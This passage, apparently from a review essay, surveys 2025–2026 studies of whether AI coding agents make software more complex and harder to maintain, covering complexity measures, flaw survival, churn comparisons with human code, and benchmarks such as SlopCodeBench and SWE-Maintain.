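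Subtracting one estimate from the other doesn't show that growth accounts for the remaining 33 points. According to the paper, the main analysis also adjusts for lines of code, and the paper doesn't explain why two analyses that both adjust for size give such different answers. The 9% may also understate the eventual effect. It is the difference Cursor makes in a month given the previous month's complexity, so the effect can build up over time.

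If teams tend to adopt Cursor just as they start building something big, their total complexity would have jumped anyway, and the first model's 41.6% would be too high. The second model is less exposed to this problem because it compares complexity at equal size. But it doesn't control for how hard the features are. A team with a new agent may attempt harder features than before, and some of the extra 9% could then be essential complexity, which no programmer could have avoided.

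*Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (2026), by Xu, Cui and colleagues, reports a similar figure using a different method. They identified 1,888 projects that adopted agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, and based their main analysis on the 603 that had a genuine period before adoption. They measured complexity per function rather than for the whole codebase, so the measure doesn't rise just because a project has more functions. Cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in Python, and cyclomatic complexity per function rose by 3% to 4% across all languages.

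Xu and colleagues describe the 11% as a quarter of the earlier estimate. Much of that difference is probably due to the change of unit, since the earlier estimate was for whole codebases. The 11% is better compared with the 9% that remained after He and colleagues controlled for size. Two teams with different samples therefore estimate that complexity rose by around a tenth, apart from the effect of codebase growth.

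Deeper nesting could explain the gap between the two complexity scores, because only the cognitive score counts nesting. The gap could also come from a difference in languages, because the 11% covers only Python. If agents tend to write many small functions, an average per function could understate the rise in complexity, as in the earlier example of one function split into five.

Xu and colleagues tested whether more complex code drives away newcomers by being harder to read. They found no significant decline in the number of newcomers after adoption, and no change in how many stayed. Newcomer numbers also didn't fall in the groups of projects where complexity had risen. If an 11% rise in complexity made code much harder to learn, fewer newcomers might have joined or stayed. However, newcomers can now ask an agent to explain the code, which would hide the effect.

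### Why the early speed disappeared

The increase in new code after adoption lasted about two months. One explanation is that the added complexity then slowed developers down, which would support the fourth premise, that excess complexity makes later changes take more work. To test this, He and colleagues estimated how complexity in one month affects the number of lines added in the next.

The paper found that each 1% rise in complexity was associated with about 0.7% fewer lines added the following month, after adjusting for codebase size and other factors. By that estimate, doubling a project's complexity would cut the lines it adds by about 39%. The paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't follow from its coefficient. More static-analysis warnings were also associated with slower work.

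But the same model credits Cursor with a large gain, a rise of 184% in lines added, or 2.84 times the usual amount. Complexity would have to rise to about 4.3 times its starting level to cancel that out:

2.84 × 4.3^(−0.718) ≈ 1

That is a rise of more than 300%, which He and colleagues round to "~3x". The measured rise in complexity was 41.6%, which would reduce lines added by about 22%. A project would still add more than twice as many lines as it did without Cursor. He and colleagues therefore conclude that complexity can't be the only reason the gain disappeared.

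They think it more likely that many developers got excited about Cursor, grew frustrated and stopped using it. Projects were still adding more code than predicted in months when somebody edited the Cursor configuration file, which fits this account. This is fairly weak evidence, because anyone editing that file is already working on the project.

More simply, part of the burst may also have happened anyway. A team that plans to write a new feature in March has a good reason to set up a coding tool then. Matching on the previous six months of activity wouldn't account for that plan. Activity would return to normal once the feature was finished, which would explain the "lost speed".

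In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), Fang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar burst and decline. They studied 608 projects whose developers had saved their chats with AI coding tools, using data from September 2024 to March 2026. Average activity fell from 19.2 commits a month before the first saved chat to 7.7 afterward. Larger and older projects had a short burst of activity before the decline. The study had no control group, and small projects often become inactive, so the drop is weak evidence about AI's effect.

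Fang and colleagues looked for signs that the software was breaking more often, though they didn't measure complexity. The share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, mostly because there were fewer commits of other kinds. Automated checks failed 27.4% of the time, about as often as before (29.1%). These records show no clear sign that the extra complexity was causing trouble.

Lines added is also a poor measure of speed when the question is whether agents write too much code. A developer who spends a month replacing five nearly identical functions with one improves the project but adds few lines, so that month would count as slow in the feedback estimate.

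### Autonomous agents in 2025

Many projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor when it was only beginning to act as an agent. Its agent features arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) instead studied agents that open their own pull requests, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Devin. It dated adoption by a project's first such pull request and included only projects with at least ten, so these projects had used the agent for real work.

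The adopters fall into two groups, each with its own matched controls. In 401 projects, the agent was the first AI coding tool to leave a trace. The other 117 had already used an AI editor such as Cursor.

| | Cursor adopters | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most adoptions | Aug 2024–Mar 2025 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Data end | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 |
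| Commits | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

*Not statistically significant.

Projects new to AI added much more code after adoption, and unlike the Cursor adopters, they were still adding well over the predicted number of lines six months later. Their complexity also rose, from 21% above the prediction in the month of adoption to about 49% five months later. Agarwal and colleagues didn't separate this rise from growth in the codebase, which would be considerable in a group adding 77% more lines a month.

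The 43% rise in complexity among projects that already used AI editors is weak evidence about what the agents did. These projects added no more code than predicted, so the rise is hard to attribute to size. But their complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the agent's first pull request, so something else was raising it, perhaps the AI editor they already had. This group also had only 73 controls for its 117 adopters.

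*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed these projects to see whether written instructions for the agent make a difference. Some teams commit files that tell the agent the project's coding standards, such as using named constants. Among the projects new to AI, complexity rose by 52.7% in those without such files and by 26.7% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24.1% and 14.0%, respectively.

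The evidence that a few pages of instructions halve the added complexity is weak. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 4% of the projects with instructions had committed them before the month of adoption. Teams that write such files may also review code more carefully or use better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge these alternative explanations and present the result as a hypothesis.

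The Cursor study gives a further reason for doubt. He and colleagues found their adopters by searching for configuration files, so every project in that study had some, and complexity there rose by 41.6%. The reanalysis also differs from the original on duplication. Both of its groups show a significant rise of about 15%, while the same projects taken together showed an insignificant 7.9%. Two groups that make up the same set of projects can't both show a rise that much larger than the whole set, so the data or the model must have changed.

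### Architecture and large projects

Complexity scores measure the code inside functions, but software can also be hard to change because of how its larger parts depend on each other. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents, most often Claude Code, with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using one. They counted architectural smells, which are warning signs in the structure of a program, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. A developer who changes one package in the circle may have to change all the others.

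Smells per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7% after adoption because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, not significant). Code growth can make a project look better when structural problems are measured per line, even though it makes complexity totals look worse.

The 12.8% figure is also useful on its own because it covers only code that stayed in the project, which is the code the first premise is about.

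Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, found that changes in technical debt depended on project size. They analyzed 1,091 open-source Python projects with an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changes after a chosen point. Technical debt in the code began to build up faster in small and medium projects but remained stable in large ones. In large projects, architectural debt shrank faster than before, but design debt rose.

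This study examines what happened as generative AI spread, which is broader than the effect of a particular project adopting an agent. It also has no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the trend. The difference between large and small projects is still plausible, because large projects usually have more reviewers and stricter rules about what gets merged, and they may have used AI for less of their code. The median Cursor adopter has three contributors, which makes it much closer in size to the projects where debt began to grow faster.

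### What the studies have in common

The studies that measured total complexity found that it rose after adoption, and the one that measured complexity per function found a smaller rise. None of the studies that compared adopters with controls found a statistically significant average decrease in complexity. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because some of the studies overlap. All three researchers on the study of autonomous agents also worked on the Cursor study, and the two studies use nearly the same method and the same tool to measure complexity. The study of instruction files reuses data from the study of autonomous agents. Xu and colleagues provide the most useful check from outside this group.

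All of these comparisons need a period before adoption, so they leave out the many projects that people built with agents from the start. Only about a third of the adopters that Xu and colleagues found had a usable period before adoption, and in about half of the projects that Fang and colleagues collected, the first saved AI chat was at least as old as the project's GitHub page. Agents probably have the most influence on the structure of projects built with them from the start, but difference-in-differences can't measure that influence.

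Cursor lets developers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and He and colleagues couldn't see which models wrote the code. Projects that adopted Cursor after its agent features arrived had slightly smaller rises in complexity and warnings than the full sample. Better models could explain that, but so could a different mix of projects. The data for the two studies with the largest estimates end in August and November 2025, so they cover no model released in 2026.

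## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

Most of the flaws that static-analysis tools can find in AI-written code are later removed, which partly contradicts the third premise, that nobody cleans up the excess code agents add. In the largest study, more than three quarters of the flaws that AI tools introduced were gone from the latest version of the code. There is little evidence on whether flaws last longer in agent-written code than in human-written code. Warnings and bug fixes are also easier to track than needless complexity, which stayed high after projects adopted Cursor.

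### Tracing a flaw to an agent

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked flaws from 302,579 AI-authored commits in 6,299 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars. They identified the commits by searching commit records for traces of AI tools, such as a tool's name or email address. They checked 100 matches by hand, and all 99 that they could still view were correct. A trace shows that a tool took part, but not that it wrote every line.

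They then ran static-analysis tools on each changed file from just before and just after the commit. A warning counts as introduced if it appears only in the later version, on a line that the commit changed. The method matches warnings by type and message as well as position, because edits can move old warnings to new lines. For example, if an agent inserts three lines near the top of a file, an old warning on line 40 moves to line 43.

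The last step was to run the same tools on the newest version of the file. If the same warning appeared beside similar code, the flaw had survived. A warning also disappears when somebody deletes or rewrites the whole file, so a flaw can disappear without anyone trying to fix it.

### What the AI-authored commits left behind

Liu and colleagues found 484,366 introduced issues in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. Of these, 89.3% were code smells (poor practices that make code harder to maintain), 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. The most common type, with 41,374 cases, was overly broad error catching, the kind of error masking that GitClear also measures. They also found 23,856 references to undefined names. In the open-source project Firecrawl, for example, Devin passed a variable called `cache` that didn't exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

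| Tool | Commits | Commits with at least one issue | Issues per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |

This isn't a ranking of the tools, because people use them for different jobs, and a commit that adds 500 lines has more room for issues than one that adds 20.

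Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present. The share was similar for issues older than nine months (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%), so issues seem to disappear either quickly or not at all. Some of those that disappeared may never have reached the main version of the software, because the researchers scanned every branch (a parallel line of work that a team may later abandon) and would have counted an issue on an abandoned branch as gone.

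The 22.7% may also understate the share of issues that remain after an ordinary commit. All the issues came from 27,677 commits, an average of 17.5 each, so a few enormous commits that were later discarded could pull the figure down. The published accuracy figures from the hand check of the tracking method imply that 48 of the 99 issues checked were still present, about twice the overall rate. Perhaps the sample contained proportionally fewer issues from enormous commits.

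Commits by AI tools also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added, although deleting messy code counts as removing its smells. The test for additions was also stricter, because a new warning had to be on a changed line to count and a removed one did not. For security issues, the commits added about three for every two they removed.

### Human flaws last too

The study has no human baseline, so the survival rate of 22.7% doesn't show that agents leave more debt than people do. Liu and colleagues argue that a reliable baseline is hard to build because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

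Suppose an agent and a human developer each add 100 warnings to a project, and a year later 23 of the agent's remain. If 40 of the human's remain, the team has fixed more of the agent's warnings than the human's, but if only 10 remain, the agent has left more than twice as many as the human.

Research from before coding agents shows that people fixed some flaws quickly but left many in place, sometimes for years. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) found that issues in open-source software that last 100 days can remain for a long time, up to 18 years in the most extreme case. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020), developers took between 9 and 16 releases to fix 80% of the detected issues. *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?* (2021) looked only at debt that developers eventually fixed, and found that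 they fixed most of it quickly but took longer over design problems. The projects and tools differ too much for a direct comparison with the 22.7%.

### Sound code or neglected code

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares 508 files that agents created with 508 that people created in the same 100 projects over the same period. The files came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests that runs to July 2025, and the researchers followed the files until the end of January 2026.

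In their first month, agent-written files received about half as many commits as human-written files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month and was small over the whole period, with 1,543 commits to agent-written files and 1,695 to human-written ones. People made 83% of the later commits to agent-written files and 93% of those to human-written files.

The reasons for the changes also differed. New features accounted for 21.8% of commits to agent-written files and 15.1% of commits to human-written files, while bug fixes accounted for 11.7% and 16.8%, respectively. Agent-written files received 181 bug-fix commits, compared with 284 for the same number of human-written files. An automatic classifier with 78% precision labeled the commits, so the exact shares are uncertain.

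Fewer edits and fixes can have two very different explanations. One is that the code is sound. For example, suppose an agent writes a file that checks whether a postcode is valid. The code is correct and the rules for postcodes don't change, so nobody edits the file for six months.

Suppose an agent writes 400 tangled lines that calculate refunds. When the company changes its refund policy, the developer can't follow the code and is afraid to change it, so they correct the result in another file. The refund file also goes six months without an edit, but the refund rules are now in two places. The study would record the extra work against the wrong file.

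Sawada and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that some agent-written files may see little use. Developers may also keep agents away from the most important files, which would leave agents with code that needs fewer changes anyway. To tell sound code from neglected code, researchers would need to know when the requirements changed and how long each change took.

### More bug fixes, perhaps less tidying

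Tracking individual lines gives results less favorable to agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent-written lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of human-written lines from the same project (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference overall.

But corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, came at a 49% higher rate in agent-written code. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human ones. Agent-written lines were also about half as likely to change in a formatting cleanup and 25% less likely to change in a refactoring, though the refactoring result was not statistically significant. These results are the closest any of these studies comes to supporting the premise that coding agents make software harder to maintain.

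The difference between agent-written and human code also varied greatly between projects. Agent-written lines changed more, relative to human lines, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Their relative rate of change was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Teams that skip review may also be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that more review would lower the rate.

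*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one. Two of the researchers judged a sample of possible fixes, and an AI model that agreed well with them judged the rest. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests.

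The agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed it. This doesn't contradict the finding that people do 83% of the maintenance, because Sawada and colleagues counted every later commit to a file, while this study counted only confirmed fixes in the first month. A higher rate of fixes is mixed evidence that agents make software harder to maintain, because it suggests that their code had more bugs but also that someone, often the agent, fixed them.

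### Why "agent code" is not one population

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from humans, all from the AIDev dataset, and followed the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Median lines changed | Median share of comment lines | Median nesting depth | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 0% | 3 | 6.1% |
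| Devin | 61 | 0% | 3 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 6.5% | 3 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 4.2% | 3 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 7.6% | 4 | 10.5% |
| Human | 52 | 0% | 3 | 11.5% |

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier change. When each agent counts equally, the average revert rate for agents' pull requests is 11.0%, almost the same as for humans. The rate across all agent pull requests is much lower, about 7.7%, because Codex wrote three quarters of them and had a low revert rate. Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate, with Codex lower and Devin higher. A study's results for "agent code" can therefore depend on which agent wrote most of it.

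The agents' code also differed in structure. Claude Code's was the most deeply nested, but its pull requests were also far larger, and larger tasks may need more complex code. Kraishan had no data on the tasks each agent was given, so the table doesn't separate the quality of the agents from the difficulty of their work.

Pull request size also distorts the study's measure of churn. The study counts later commits to a pull request's most-changed file per 100 lines in the pull request, so one later commit gives a score of 1.9 for a 52-line pull request and 0.2 for a 495-line one. Claude Code had by far the lowest median churn, at 0.5 compared with 5.3 for humans, but the raw number of later commits hardly differed.

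The comparison with human pull requests has two weaknesses. First, the human pull requests all come from projects that agents also worked on, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those projects. The revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of them come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. Second, Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of later commits to the same file, but some of those commits may have undone somebody else's change.

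### How far the method decides the answer

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such choices affect the results. Their earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), had found that agent-written lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of human-written lines in the same projects. They reanalyzed that data, from 215 AIDev projects, in 88 ways, varying for example how they tracked a line and whether they gave equal weight to each line or to each pull request.

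Code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees, lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and a shorter time in one. Copilot accounted for most of this effect. For Devin, 40 of 44 analyses found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because comparisons within the same projects could detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

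When the researchers applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how commits were labeled. Agent-written code received 32% fewer corrective changes when keyword rules labeled the commits and 37% more when AI models did, and neither result was statistically significant. Xia and Miller had more data, and their labels agreed closely with a manual check, so their 49% figure may still be right, but it needs confirming on other projects.

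Every human baseline here contains some AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 supposedly human pull requests and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI use that the dataset had missed. The true share is probably higher, since some AI use leaves no sign.

If the hidden AI code behaves like the rest, it makes the two groups look more alike. Take the bug-fix figures of 4.0% for agent-written lines and 2.7% for human ones, a ratio of about 1.5. If 30% of the "human" lines actually came from agents, the true human rate *h* would follow from:

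2.7 = 0.7 × *h* + 0.3 × 4.0

This gives a human rate of about 2.1% and a ratio of about 1.9. With only 5.5% hidden AI code, the ratio would barely change.

One way around the problem is to use human code from before agents existed. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to do this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, a registered report, which sets out a study's design before there are any results. They will restore projects to their state just before developers fixed an issue, using only fixes made before 2021, and have agents fix the same issue without seeing the project's history. They will then compare the agents' fixes with the developers' using static-analysis tools.

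This design would cleanly test whether agents add more flaws than people do, unless the models memorized the original fixes during training. It can't show whether those flaws would last, because no team will maintain the agents' versions. The researchers instead plan to estimate the long-term effect by adding up the differences between individual fixes.

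## Whether agents find agent-written code harder to extend

Agents complete fewer tasks when they start from agent-written code than when they start from human code. The difference was about 5.5 percentage points in two experiments, but their results conflict on the cause. In one, the difference disappeared when the inherited code passed all its earlier tests, which suggests that leftover bugs do more harm than messy code. In the other, there was a difference even though all the inherited code had passed its tests.

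These experiments measure the effort needed for the next change more directly than complexity scores or commit histories can. Researchers give an agent existing code and a new task, then record whether it succeeds and the resources it uses. Failures count toward that effort because someone has to try again or do the work by hand. The results apply only to agents, and the next section covers human developers who extend AI-assisted code.

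### Agents extending their own programs

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them several times. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but it doesn't see its earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

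In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth automatic fixes, and the fifth three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

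Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in functions that are already complex. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

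verbosity = duplicated or wasteful lines ÷ all lines

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 15, which gives it a mass of 15 × 10 = 150. It also has ten small functions of 9 lines with a complexity of 3, each with a mass of 9. Erosion is 150 ÷ 240, or 63%. If the agent adds the next feature inside the large function, which grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 20, erosion rises to 73%. If it puts the feature in five more small functions instead, erosion falls to 53%, although the large function is as complex as ever. (This also makes the formula possible to game, which a later section discusses.)

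Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity from 13 to 92. Opus 4.7 had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

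Erosion and verbosity varied a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 averaged 0.49 for erosion and 0.32 for verbosity, while Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76 and 0.48. Yet each passed all the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly asks for, at about two thirds of checkpoints.

None of this shows that eroded code is harder to extend. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues correlate the state of the code at one checkpoint with the results at the next. Erosion had practically no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). That doesn't prove that large programs slow agents down, because later checkpoints have more code and may also have harder requirements.

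The evidence that old features stop working is much clearer. A checkpoint counts as solved in isolation if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint's new requirements, and as strictly solved if it also passes every test from earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 had the best results on both measures, solving 28.1% of checkpoints in isolation and 14.8% strictly. So at nearly half of the checkpoints where its new features worked, some older requirement failed. No model strictly solved every checkpoint of any problem.

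### Human projects, better prompts and newer models

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same formulas to up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Verbosity rose | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
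| Growth in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The agents' code was twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose as the human code, but the comparison is inexact because human developers weren't asked to write the same 36 programs. The human projects are all still maintained, so the sample leaves out abandoned ones. The agents were told only to satisfy the specification. Growth rates are even harder to compare, because a checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small program, while a sampled commit may be any change to a large one. The rules for identifying wasteful code also came partly from patterns that people had noticed in agents' work.

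A better prompt removes much of the gap between agent and human code. Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a prompt that lists habits to avoid, such as giant functions and needless error catching. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below that of the average human project, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, about the same as the human average. Erosion fell by 34% and 45% for the other two models. This is better evidence that instructions help than the earlier comparison of projects with and without instruction files, because here the same models did the same tasks with and without the prompt.

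The prompt improved the initial code but generally didn't slow its decline. The code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, though GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish. Such prompts may also reduce correctness. The share of strictly solved checkpoints fell by an average of 2.4 points with this prompt and 3.6 points with another that told the agent to plan first. But each prompt was run only once, and 2.4 points is only about five of 196 checkpoints, so that drop could easily be chance. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

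The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, had results for several newer models by November 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
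| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. The best strict result has risen from 29 checkpoints to 32. Erosion has hardly improved, and GPT 6 Sol's medium-effort run has the highest erosion score on the leaderboard. Verbosity has fallen more, and GPT 6 Astra's 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19. However, the set of patterns counted as wasteful seems to have grown since the human projects were scored, so the two figures may not be comparable.

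More effort seems to produce tidier code. Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra-high, which cost about four times as much. But GPT 5.4 still has the lowest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.28, from a run whose scores match those in the earlier test of the prompt against bad habits. The leaderboard gives averages, not trends, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code gets worse more slowly.

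### When a human or an agent writes the first step

SlopCodeBench has no human version of each program for an agent to extend. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, supply that comparison with a method called CodeThread, which turns one task from an existing benchmark into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, leaving their names and inputs. An agent rewrites them from a description. The original code serves as the human version.
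2. An agent attempts the original benchmark task twice, once on the human version and once on the agent's.

The agent's rewrite has to pass the tests that the original code passed. It also has to fail the tests for the second step, because otherwise there would be nothing left to do. Both versions therefore behave the same on these tests at the start of the second step.

The table shows how the share of solved tasks changed when agents built on agent-written code instead of human code. It covers the tasks common to all four models. The bottom row and the task counts for the first three benchmarks are calculated from the published percentages.

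| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Overall, the models solved 51.2% of tasks when starting from human code and 45.8% when starting from agent code, a difference of 5.5 points. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where tasks often involve changes to several files.

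Some of the exceptions rest on very few tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gain on FeatBench is one task out of 16, and each result on SWE-bench Multilingual is one task out of 32. GPT-5 is a more serious exception because it solved 187 of the 406 tasks from either starting point.

Across every task that each model attempted in both conditions, starting from human code and starting from agent code led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only from human code in 64.3% of these (about 292) and only from agent code in the other 35.7% (about 162). Patel and colleagues ran each condition once, and the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so many of these differences are probably random. But random differences would split about evenly, and a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

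The researchers then looked for features that separate the two groups of cases. Four standard measures of the first-step code, including cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and length, didn't distinguish them. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no association.

This is weaker evidence against complexity scores than it looks. The descriptions gave the agent step-by-step instructions for implementing each function, so the two versions may not have differed much in structure. The interval for cyclomatic complexity, 0.53 to 1.61, is also consistent with a sizable effect in either direction.

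When the agent's code treated bad input or errors differently from the human code, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, suppose the original delivery-fee function raises an error when an order has no weight, and the agent's rewrite treats the missing weight as zero. Both versions pass tests that always include a weight, but the agent's version fails if the tests for the next task check for the error.

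An AI model identified these differences, and a manual check confirmed 48 of 50 labels. These differences explain only a minority of the failures. In the 262 cases where only the human version led to success, the model traced 54 failures (20.6%) to a difference left over from the first step and classified 195 as unrelated.

### Two histories of the same project

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real project histories instead of deleted functions. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own.

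The researchers first replayed the developers' changes and checked that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, except where a developer had deliberately changed the behavior. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the cause must be the agent's code. The agents never see these tests.

The experiment used five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers' (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own changes, and the average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a gap of 14.0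 points.

An early mistake can spread to later work, as happened in unidiff, a project that reads files listing changes to code. The first task was to make unidiff accept the same content as a string. Claude Code split the string into lines, which removed the line endings and broke the feature. The next task was to accept strings in another part of the program. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed.

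Such failures were common. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test before the next task began.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

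The figures are percentage-point differences from the developers' history. The group with failing tests accounts for over 90% of the 5.6-point gap and all of the 14.0-point gap. Some of the larger gap is due to the definition, which counts an inherited failure against the agent even if it does the new task perfectly. But agents also did worse on the new task.

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code that passes its earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. The +2.7 in the last row doesn't show that it is better, because the interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1 and so includes zero. The attempts labeled as agent history also happened to score 1.8 points higher on the first task of each sequence, where both attempts start from identical code.

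A small disadvantage also remains possible. For the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, which is consistent with a loss of three points.

Agents also used about the same number of tokens whichever history they started from. On the 325 tasks they fully solved from both histories, they used a median of about 3% more tokens when starting from their own, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenHands was the exception, using 19% more.

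### Messy code and inherited regressions

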